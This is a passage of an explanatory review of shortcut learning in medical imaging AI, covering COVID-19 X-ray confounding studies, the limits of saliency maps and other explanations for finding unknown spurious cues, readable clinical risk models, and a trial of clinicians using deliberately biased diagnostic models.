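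But the Indiana test could expose this shortcut only because it was specific to the two training hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that cues from common medical practice "may even generalize well". Portable scanners are one such cue, because staff use them for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. A model that learns to recognise portable scans could score well at many hospitals but be of little use to a doctor who already knows how ill the patient is.

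### The COVID-19 X-ray study

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks were trained on COVID-19-positive images from one source and negative images from another. They call this near worst-case confounding. With this split, any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly, so a model can do well by recognising the source.

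The researchers trained models in the same way and built two datasets to test them on.

| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 408 images of 262 patients, from figures in papers and from websites | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at the NIH |
| Second | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients at several hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

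The first dataset resembles those in the published studies. The second was meant to be a better case, because all its images came from one region and the same research team had released them. But the images came from different periods, and only the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals.

Models trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. This presumably means half of the margin over guessing, because half of even a perfect AUROC would be 0.5, the score for guessing. Models trained on the second dataset also did well on its own images and poorly on the first dataset, which surprised the researchers. Collecting images from a single region had not removed the problem.

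DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) published the final version under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training. Network design made little difference, but changes to the data had a large effect.

#### Other explanations for the drop

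The researchers tested some possible explanations for the drop in performance, including that the networks were too complex. They found the same gap with a smaller network, with a logistic regression on ready-made image features, and with a network that predicted only COVID-19 instead of fifteen conditions at once.

The gap may have arisen because the label "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in journal articles are likely to show signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The researchers therefore relabeled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

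DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are the best explanation. These checks alone don't quite establish that, because images cropped from journal figures may also differ in quality, which could lower the accuracy of even a model that uses no shortcut. Changing the images directly gives stronger evidence.

#### Swapping the side markers

Radiographers place a marker in the image to show left from right, and marker styles differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, then measured the change in the model's log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of COVID-19 to the probability of no COVID-19.

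The log odds for the other image rose by 13.85 when it was given the marker from the COVID-19 image. That multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to move a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. The opposite swap lowered the log odds for the COVID-19 image by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280.

Any change to an image might affect the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from their p-values, only four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than swapping the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. Nothing else in the images had changed, so blurrier pictures or sicker patients can't explain the result. But the result comes from a single pair of images, so it shows how strongly a marker can affect the output, not how much of the models' overall performance depended on markers.

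The researchers did a similar test of patient positioning. The shoulders tended to be at the very top of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image without COVID-19 raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than almost all random patches did.

#### Shortcuts that work at both sites

The external test exposed shortcuts that stopped working on the second dataset. But the difference in positioning existed in both datasets, so a model that used it could benefit in both. The models kept about half of their predictive performance on the second dataset, and some of that may have come from positioning rather than real signs of disease.

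DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed through the chest from the front or from the back). These networks worked well on both internal and external images. If more of the COVID-19 patients are men in both places, a model that recognises men will gain accuracy in both, so the external test won't reveal the shortcut.

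The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the models' performance, because they attribute the half that was lost and some of the half that remained to shortcuts. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. For positioning, they showed that changing the image changes the output, but for sex and projection, they showed only that a network can recognise them. A model may contain such information without relying on it much, as with age in Brown and colleagues' effusion models.

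The final version still recommends external validation, along with better training data and a better choice of what to predict. Recommending external validation makes sense because the external test did find a serious problem, even though it couldn't show that the remaining performance was genuine.

These models probably did little direct harm. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

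#### A dataset with both groups from the same hospitals

DeGrave and Janizek advise each hospital in a study to contribute patients both with and without COVID-19. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues compared two models. One was trained on data of this kind from Henry Ford Health in the United States, and the other on COVIDx, a public collection.

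| Training data | Internal AUROC | University of Wisconsin | Hospitals in Valencia | US multi-centre collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Of the two models, the one with the perfect internal score performed much worse elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers trained networks called "shortcut detectives". They took 46,894 X-rays from patients with no findings, split them at random and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. Then they trained the networks to tell the halves apart. None of the X-rays showed disease, so the networks could learn to do this only from contrast or sharpness.

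On COVIDx, these networks separated the COVID-19 images from the others with an AUROC of 0.81 using contrast and 0.84 using sharpness. On the three outside sources, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. The COVIDx model therefore likely failed because it relied on differences in contrast and sharpness, which painting out the markers wouldn't remove.

The Henry Ford model's steady performance on external tests is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite it as support for their assumption that the model's training data contain no contrast or sharpness shortcut, but a shortcut present at every hospital would produce the same result. The detectives' scores of close to 0.5 on the Henry Ford images are better support, though they don't rule out cues such as age or sex.

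### Predicting the external score without external data

Outside data can be hard to get, so Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues tried to predict a model's external AUROC from internal data alone (*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, 2024). They used 13 datasets with 207,487 patients, covering X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge summaries.

Their method is to destroy the information that a doctor would use and see how well a model can still predict the label. For an X-ray, they shuffle all the pixels at random. This removes every shape, including the heart and lungs, but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. They train a second model on the shuffled images. If it does better than guessing, it must be using overall brightness or something similar, which often depends on the scanner and its settings. They then subtract this advantage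 from the normal model's score:

estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − (shuffled AUROC − 0.5).

For a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, the internal AUROC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUROC 0.63, so the estimate is about 0.72. The model's actual AUROC was 0.73 at Stanford and 0.76 at the NIH. Other results varied more (small mismatches with the formula come from rounding):

| Training data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external |
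|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries (readmission) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average, all training datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The paper reports that internal tests overestimate performance by up to 20% on average and that its method comes within 4%, meaning differences in AUROC of 0.20 and 0.04. But the 0.04 is an average in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, is about 0.05. Guessing 0.68 every time would have given an average error of about 0.06, though that number could only have been chosen in hindsight. So the method is good at showing that internal scores are inflated, but these results are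 weaker evidence that it can predict which models will do better than others.

The method assumes that whatever survives shuffling won't help at another hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues tested this by running the shuffled models on shuffled outside data. The average AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. For ECGs it was 0.60, so some of the surviving signal carried over, which may partly explain why that estimate was 0.18 too low. Disease can also change the brightness of an image, and the method would then subtract a real sign as if it were a shortcut. The method also assumes that researchers train the shuffled model properly. A developer who made little effort could report a low shuffled score and claim that the data have no bias.

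Shuffling can't reveal a shortcut that depends on shape or position, such as the height of the shoulders. If a shortcut like that also works at other hospitals, it will raise both the estimated and the actual external score, so the estimate could be accurate even though the model relies on the shortcut.

### Separating a shortcut from ordinary shift

Some recent studies try to find out what causes a drop in performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) examines models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Such a model may do worse at a new hospital because the scans look different or because the experts there draw the outlines differently. The researchers reweight the training hospital's cases to resemble the new hospital's in only one of these ways, then estimate how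 much performance changes. The estimate can depend on which difference they introduce first, so they average over both orders.

The data came from 53 patients, four centres and seven experts. When only the expert was supposed to change, differences in outlining accounted on average for 7.4 percentage points of the change in performance, and differences in the scans for 1.6. When the centre changed, the scans accounted for 6.5 points and the outlining for 2.6. The results varied widely between comparisons, with standard deviations larger than these averages. The method also doesn't distinguish between a scanner that blurs the lesions and one that lacks a cue the model relied on, because both count as differences in the scans.

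Reweighting can also test whether a different mix of cases is enough to explain a drop in performance. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), correcting for changes in the inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. This suggests the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, as it would if a shortcut stopped working. But that relation would also change if the disease itself differed between populations. The researchers also suspect their samples were too small for the correction to work well.

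A more direct approach is to control the shortcut in the test data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds artificial cues to training images, then tests models on images where the cues are equally common in ill and healthy patients, images without cues, and images from a different source. If a model does badly only on the images from a different source, the cause is probably ordinary shift. The results can still be hard to interpret, because models trained on clean images also did much worse when the cues were present. Those models had never learned to use the cues, so the cues must have disturbed them in some other way.

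Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own pattern of noise and faults in the images. Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting ultrasound. The researchers corrected the images from two of the machines as well as they could, but a network could still tell which machine an image came from, with an AUROC of 1.0. With images at several wavelengths, the AUROC was 0.98 even for a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres.

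They then trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that mostly affects the legs, using images of 153 patients and 142 healthy volunteers. By choosing which images to include, they controlled how strongly the disease was correlated with the machine that took the image. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 or −1 if knowing which machine was used is enough to predict the disease perfectly. If half the people are ill and each machine took half the images, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means one machine took 75% of the images of ill people and 25% of those of healthy people.

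A model trained with a link of that strength did well on test data with the same link or a stronger one in the same direction. Its AUROC fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the link in the test data. A model trained without the link did about equally well on all the test sets. All the tests used the same two machines, so unfamiliar or blurry images can't explain the drop. The biased model also tended to classify people scanned on one machine as ill and people scanned on the other as healthy. This bias appeared even at a training phi of 0.25, which under the same assumptions means a split of 62.5% to 37.5%.

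The two machines were different versions of the same product, and identical machines might be harder to tell apart. The disease was also hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, which makes a model more likely to rely on an easy cue like the machine. For a disease with obvious signs, an equally strong link between machine and disease might do less harm.

An ordinary external test gives a result for only one value of phi, and usually nobody knows which. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how the new hospital assigns patients to its machines. Varying the link, as Bender and colleagues did, solves this only for a cue that someone has recorded. The result can also become outdated, because sensor wear and software updates can change the fingerprint a machine leaves in its images. This is one reason for hospitals to repeat local validation.

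## Can explanations of a model's output reveal an unknown shortcut?

Tests on patients show how often a model is right, but not what it bases its answers on. An evaluator could try to find out which parts of an X-ray, or which training cases, led to a particular output. For neural networks, this usually means a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Such explanations can help confirm that a model relies on a visible cue someone already suspects, but they are poor at revealing a cue nobody has thought of. The alternative is to use a model simple enough for people to read, an approach that exposed an unsuspected shortcut in at least one well-known case.

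### How the explanations are made

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses gradients. A program runs an X-ray through the model to get a pneumonia score, then calculates how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It ignores the plus and minus signs and draws the results as a picture. If brightening a pixel in the printed triangle would raise the score by 0.05, and brightening one in the lungs by the same amount would raise it by 0.001, the triangle pixel will be fifty times brighter than the lung pixel on the map.

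One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A third, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

A *concept-activation test* measures whether the model responds to an idea that a person has chosen, such as "triangle". The best-known version is TCAV. The checker collects images with and without triangles, runs them through the model, and records the numbers that each image produces in one of the inner layers. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of numbers, and its weights, θ, give the direction in which images become more triangle-like. For an X-ray with inner numbers h and pneumonia score s,

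sensitivity = ∇ₕs · θ,

which is the rate at which the score rises as h moves in that direction. If the sensitivity is reliably positive across many X-rays, the model treats triangles as evidence of pneumonia.

A *ranking of influential training cases* traces an output back to the data. For one test X-ray, the method estimates how the model's error would change if a given training image had counted slightly more, and it does the same for every other training image. Retraining the model each time would take too long, so researchers use an approximation:

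influence = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gₜ and gᵢ describe how the error on the test image and on training image i changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the overall training error. Roughly, a training image is influential if learning from it changes the weights in a way that affects the error on the test image. If the model relies on the triangle, the most influential training X-rays for a test X-ray with a triangle should also have triangles, even if their lungs look different.

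### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To test whether explanations would reveal such a shortcut, the researchers built models with shortcuts they had planted.

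The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five classes of bone age, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of only one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the researchers class the blur as non-visible.

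A model trained on such images might still ignore the cue, so the researchers defined a *spurious score*. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, then measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. If adding the tag to 200 such hand X-rays makes the model classify 180 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The experiment therefore compares models at the two extremes, but many real models probably fall in between, where a shortcut should be harder to detect.

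The researchers then compared saliency maps using a standard index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They used three measures:

- *Known spurious signal detection* compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map, on which only the cue is bright. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the spurious and the normal model's maps of an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who looks only at such images would see nothing unusual.
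- *False alarm* compares the two models' maps of an image containing the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the map looks much the same whether or not the model uses the cue.

The table gives the results for bone age. It groups plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as a range because they performed similarly, and lists Guided Backpropagation separately.

| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
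|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, and the results for the stripes were similar. But the maps of normal models also partly highlighted the tag, with a similarity to the ideal map of between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. One likely reason is that tags have sharp edges, and saliency maps tend to highlight edges (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*).

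For the blur, the maps barely resembled the ideal. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because a table in the paper's appendix gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that also found such maps ineffective for non-visible cues.

The "cause for concern" values are also hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that maps of images without the cue don't reveal the shortcut. But except for Guided Backpropagation, the values across all three tasks were between 0.22 and 0.42. That is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two models' maps differed. The difference may not have looked like a warning sign, though, and the engineer in the example has no normal model for comparison. Retraining a model can also change its maps,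 so it would help to know how similar the maps of two normal models are.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut, the concept-activation test detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. A checker who tests sensible concepts but not the tag would therefore have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

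Rankings of training cases revealed the shortcut if the test image contained the cue and the checker noticed that the top training images had it too. A ranking could falsely reassure a checker who didn't notice this. Researchers sometimes judge a ranking by the share of top training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose in the spurious models because the planted cue appears in only one class, so a model that matches images by the cue also matches them by class.

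Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can identify a model's reliance on a visible cue "provided the signal is known ahead of time by the practitioner". To use a map, the practitioner has to choose an image with the cue and explain the score for the right class. To use a concept test, they have to name the cue and collect examples of it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same researchers ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. To judge models that recognise dog breeds, participants used SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images or, in a control condition, only the models' predictions. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).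 The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results tended to reject the spurious model. Without a warning, explanations helped somewhat, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. One-point differences may also mean little, since people with a warning and no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one. The task was to judge dog breeds, so the study can't show how radiologists would do with X-rays.

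### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that an explanation may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people fail to see it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In their test with artificial explanations, the "cause for concern" measure hardly distinguished ideal maps from pure noise, with values of 0.991 and 0.996 respectively.

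They therefore replaced the human judge with a classifier. They added one of three cues to simple computer-generated images of shapes: a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

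The score comes from information theory. An ideal classifier's average loss, in bits, would be 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of model. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Trained classifiers usually fall short of the ideal, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

On one set of images, saliency maps scored 0.72 to 0.83, influential training examples 0.80 to 0.89 and a concept method 0.71 to 0.74. On a second set, saliency maps scored 0.99 to 1.00 and the other methods 0.57 to 0.87. On that second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on maps of images that had no cue and belonged to a different class, although the researchers saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

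Cardozo and colleagues are right that a model's explanations can contain information about a shortcut. But training the classifier takes dozens of models with the cue planted in them, so someone has to know what the cue is. It is unknown only to the person who later uses the classifier. The experiments also don't show that a classifier trained on models that rely on stripes would recognise one that relies on squares. A hospital with one finished model and no particular shortcut in mind would have nothing to train such a classifier on.

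### Comparing maps between models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, OSCAR, which also lets a program compare the maps but needs only three models. Suppose a checker suspects that a model for effusion uses the patient's sex as a shortcut. The checker trains a baseline model for effusion on data in which the disease is equally common in men and women, and another model that predicts sex. For each of the three models, a program makes saliency maps of the test images, divides each map into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images.

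The effusion model and the sex model might focus on the same regions simply because any chest model would. OSCAR therefore uses the baseline model's ranking to predict the other two and keeps only the residuals, the part of each ranking that the baseline can't account for. The main result is the correlation between these residuals:

ρ = corr(e_effusion, e_sex).

A high value means that the effusion model departs from the baseline in the direction of the sex model.

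The researchers tried this on a training set in which 4,975 of 5,000 X-rays with effusion were of women, and 4,975 of 5,000 without it were of men. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. In the first type, the inner layers contained nearly as much information about sex after balanced training (AUROC 0.909) as after skewed training (0.924). As in the earlier study of age and effusion, a model could contain the information without relying on it much, and OSCAR detected the difference in reliance.

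Locating a shortcut helps most when the shortcut is concentrated in particular regions of the image. In photographs of faces, where the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the researchers reduced the weight of the regions that OSCAR had identified. For one network, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. In the X-rays, where the sex-related regions were spread out, the same correction raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and slightly lowered it for the other.

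OSCAR works even when nobody can see the cue, which is an advantage over looking at maps. But the checker has to name a suspected attribute, have it on record for every patient, and have enough data for a balanced baseline. The images also have to be aligned so that a region shows the same part of the body in each one. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* warns that hospitals record such attributes too inconsistently for anyone to track every possible shortcut.

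Other researchers try to automate the search for candidate shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many separate features. An AI system then scores each feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious), using chest X-rays with an overlay that marks where the feature is most active. This could save people from examining every feature. But the system's instructions include the fact that every collapsed lung in the training data comes with a chest drain, and they list drains, tubes, electrodes, image borders and printed text as spurious. They also include a general definition of spurious, so the system might flag something unlisted, but in this case the shortcut is already in the instructions.

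There are better examples of finding a cue that nobody listed, at least in text. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) applied a method for finding such cues to a classifier that labels chest X-ray notes as "finding" or "no finding". The method linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to "no finding", because notes about healthy patients often mention the examination itself. The first phrase had a small but real effect on the classifier. Adding it to every note raised accuracy on "no finding" notes by 2.1% and lowered accuracy on "finding" notes by 2.2%.

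A person can read the words in a text and judge which might be shortcuts, but images have no ready-made list of candidates. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Cues that a map can't display

Radiologists generally believe that a patient's race is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from a different collection than the one used for training, the networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98. The obvious explanations didn't account for this, since predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, from diagnoses at most 0.61,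 and from age, sex, disease and body build combined 0.65.

The researchers then looked for the part of the image that contained the information about race. They divided X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. Networks also predicted race well from images filtered to leave only fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise these images as X-rays. No region mattered consistently, and the researchers call their saliency maps "non-contributory".

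A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are, so it can reveal a shortcut only if the cue occupies its own part of the image. If the map for a pneumonia model is bright in a corner, something is clearly wrong. A cue spread over the whole image will instead make the map bright everywhere, or in patches that vary from patient to patient. Some of those patches will be over the lungs, where a doctor expects them. The map would look equally reassuring whether the model had used the shadow of an infection there or a faint texture that reveals the patient's race or the scanner. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

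Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show that the information is available in the images, but not that models for disease use it. They write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", which goes beyond their own experiments, although they cite earlier studies that found unequal accuracy across racial groups. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends stronger evidence, such as changing the suspected cue while leaving the signs of disease alone. Researchers could do this with COVID-19 X-rays by swapping side markers between images. The test is much harder for race because no one has isolated the cue. Researchers can still compare error rates between racial groups if hospitals record race, which is one reason Gichoya and colleagues want datasets to include it.

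### Models that people can read

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project was meant to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

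The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might send these patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low. Asthma is therefore a shortcut, because it predicted survival only while doctors treated patients who had it as high-risk.

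The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so appear low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

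Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each of the model's 56 terms, f, is a curve or a small heat map that a doctor can look at, and raising their total by 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and the researchers could remove it by setting that term to zero. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody on the original project had noticed these patterns, and the researchers suspect the same cause, earlier or more intensive care. They could find these cues by recognising them as odd, without having to think of them beforehand.

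Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In the slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model is right for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The corrected value can't be estimated from the data, because few of the asthma patients went without the extra care. An expert has to set the term to zero or redraw it by judgement.

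Rudin turns this approach into a general rule that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. Part of the argument concerns explanations that imitate the original model. A perfect imitation could replace the original, and one that agrees with it in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even a close imitation can use different inputs. In data on reoffending, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule based on race could closely match a model that uses only age and history. Such an explanation could point to a shortcut that the model doesn't use, or miss one that it does. A gradient map is calculated from the model itself rather than from an imitation, but it doesn't show how the model uses the pixels.

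Rudin argues that the difference in accuracy between readable and complex models is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful measurements in a table. The evidence here supports this answer to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. On the pneumonia data, the readable model had an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.846 and 0.849 for two more complex methods. When trained on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783, the same as the best complex method. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains and that readability is harder to define, but argues that designers can make models partly readable without losing accuracy.

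A more serious problem is that a model can have too many terms for anyone to inspect closely. The hospital readmission model had over 4,000. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, and for each of three patients they show the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk. But a shortcut that matters only for a small group of patients could rank low on the overall list.

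Readers also have to notice that something in the explanation is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors know. The same model assigned lower risk to patients whose blood urea had not been measured, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. That rule also reflects the staff's judgement, but it seems so reasonable that a reader might overlook it. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had trouble finding the mistakes of simple linear models of house prices, even when they could see the models' weights.

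Finally, a readable model shows only the inputs it was given. The asthma pattern was visible because the dataset had a column for asthma. Without that column, asthma patients would still have received intensive care and survived more often, and the model might have linked the lower risk to wheezing or chronic lung disease instead. A readable score sheet for X-rays could have a line such as "shadow in the left lung: three points", but something first has to decide whether there is a shadow. If a neural network decides, it could use the triangle, and the score sheet would still look sensible.

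## Can clinicians catch the errors that a shortcut causes?

A model that relies on a shortcut may do little harm if the doctors who use it catch its mistakes. Regulators partly rely on them to do so. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), the European Union's AI Act calls for people to oversee AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare and to accept or reject its output. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

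The argument for the clinician as a safeguard has three premises:

1. The clinician forms a view of the patient that doesn't depend on the model.
2. When the model is wrong, the clinician's view differs from its output, and the clinician notices.
3. The clinician then overrules the model, but doesn't overrule it when it is right.

All three conditions have to hold for the same patient. If each held 80% of the time, given the ones before it, clinicians would catch only 51% of the model's errors.

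The main reason to doubt that clinicians will catch these errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. A pneumonia model that relies on a printed triangle could cause both by flagging healthy patients whose X-rays have the triangle and giving low scores to ill patients whose X-rays don't.

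### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians can catch a model's errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

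The first two cases came without AI, and on these the clinicians' judgements were right 73.0% of the time. The next six came with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. In three of the six, the scores came from a standard model. In the other three, one of the scores was biased. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three kinds of bias, of which each clinician saw only one:

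- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or older
- a high COPD score for every patient whose X-ray had gone through a certain image filter

The researchers didn't tell clinicians which kind of model they were seeing. Half of the clinicians also saw a saliency heatmap laid over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

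| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

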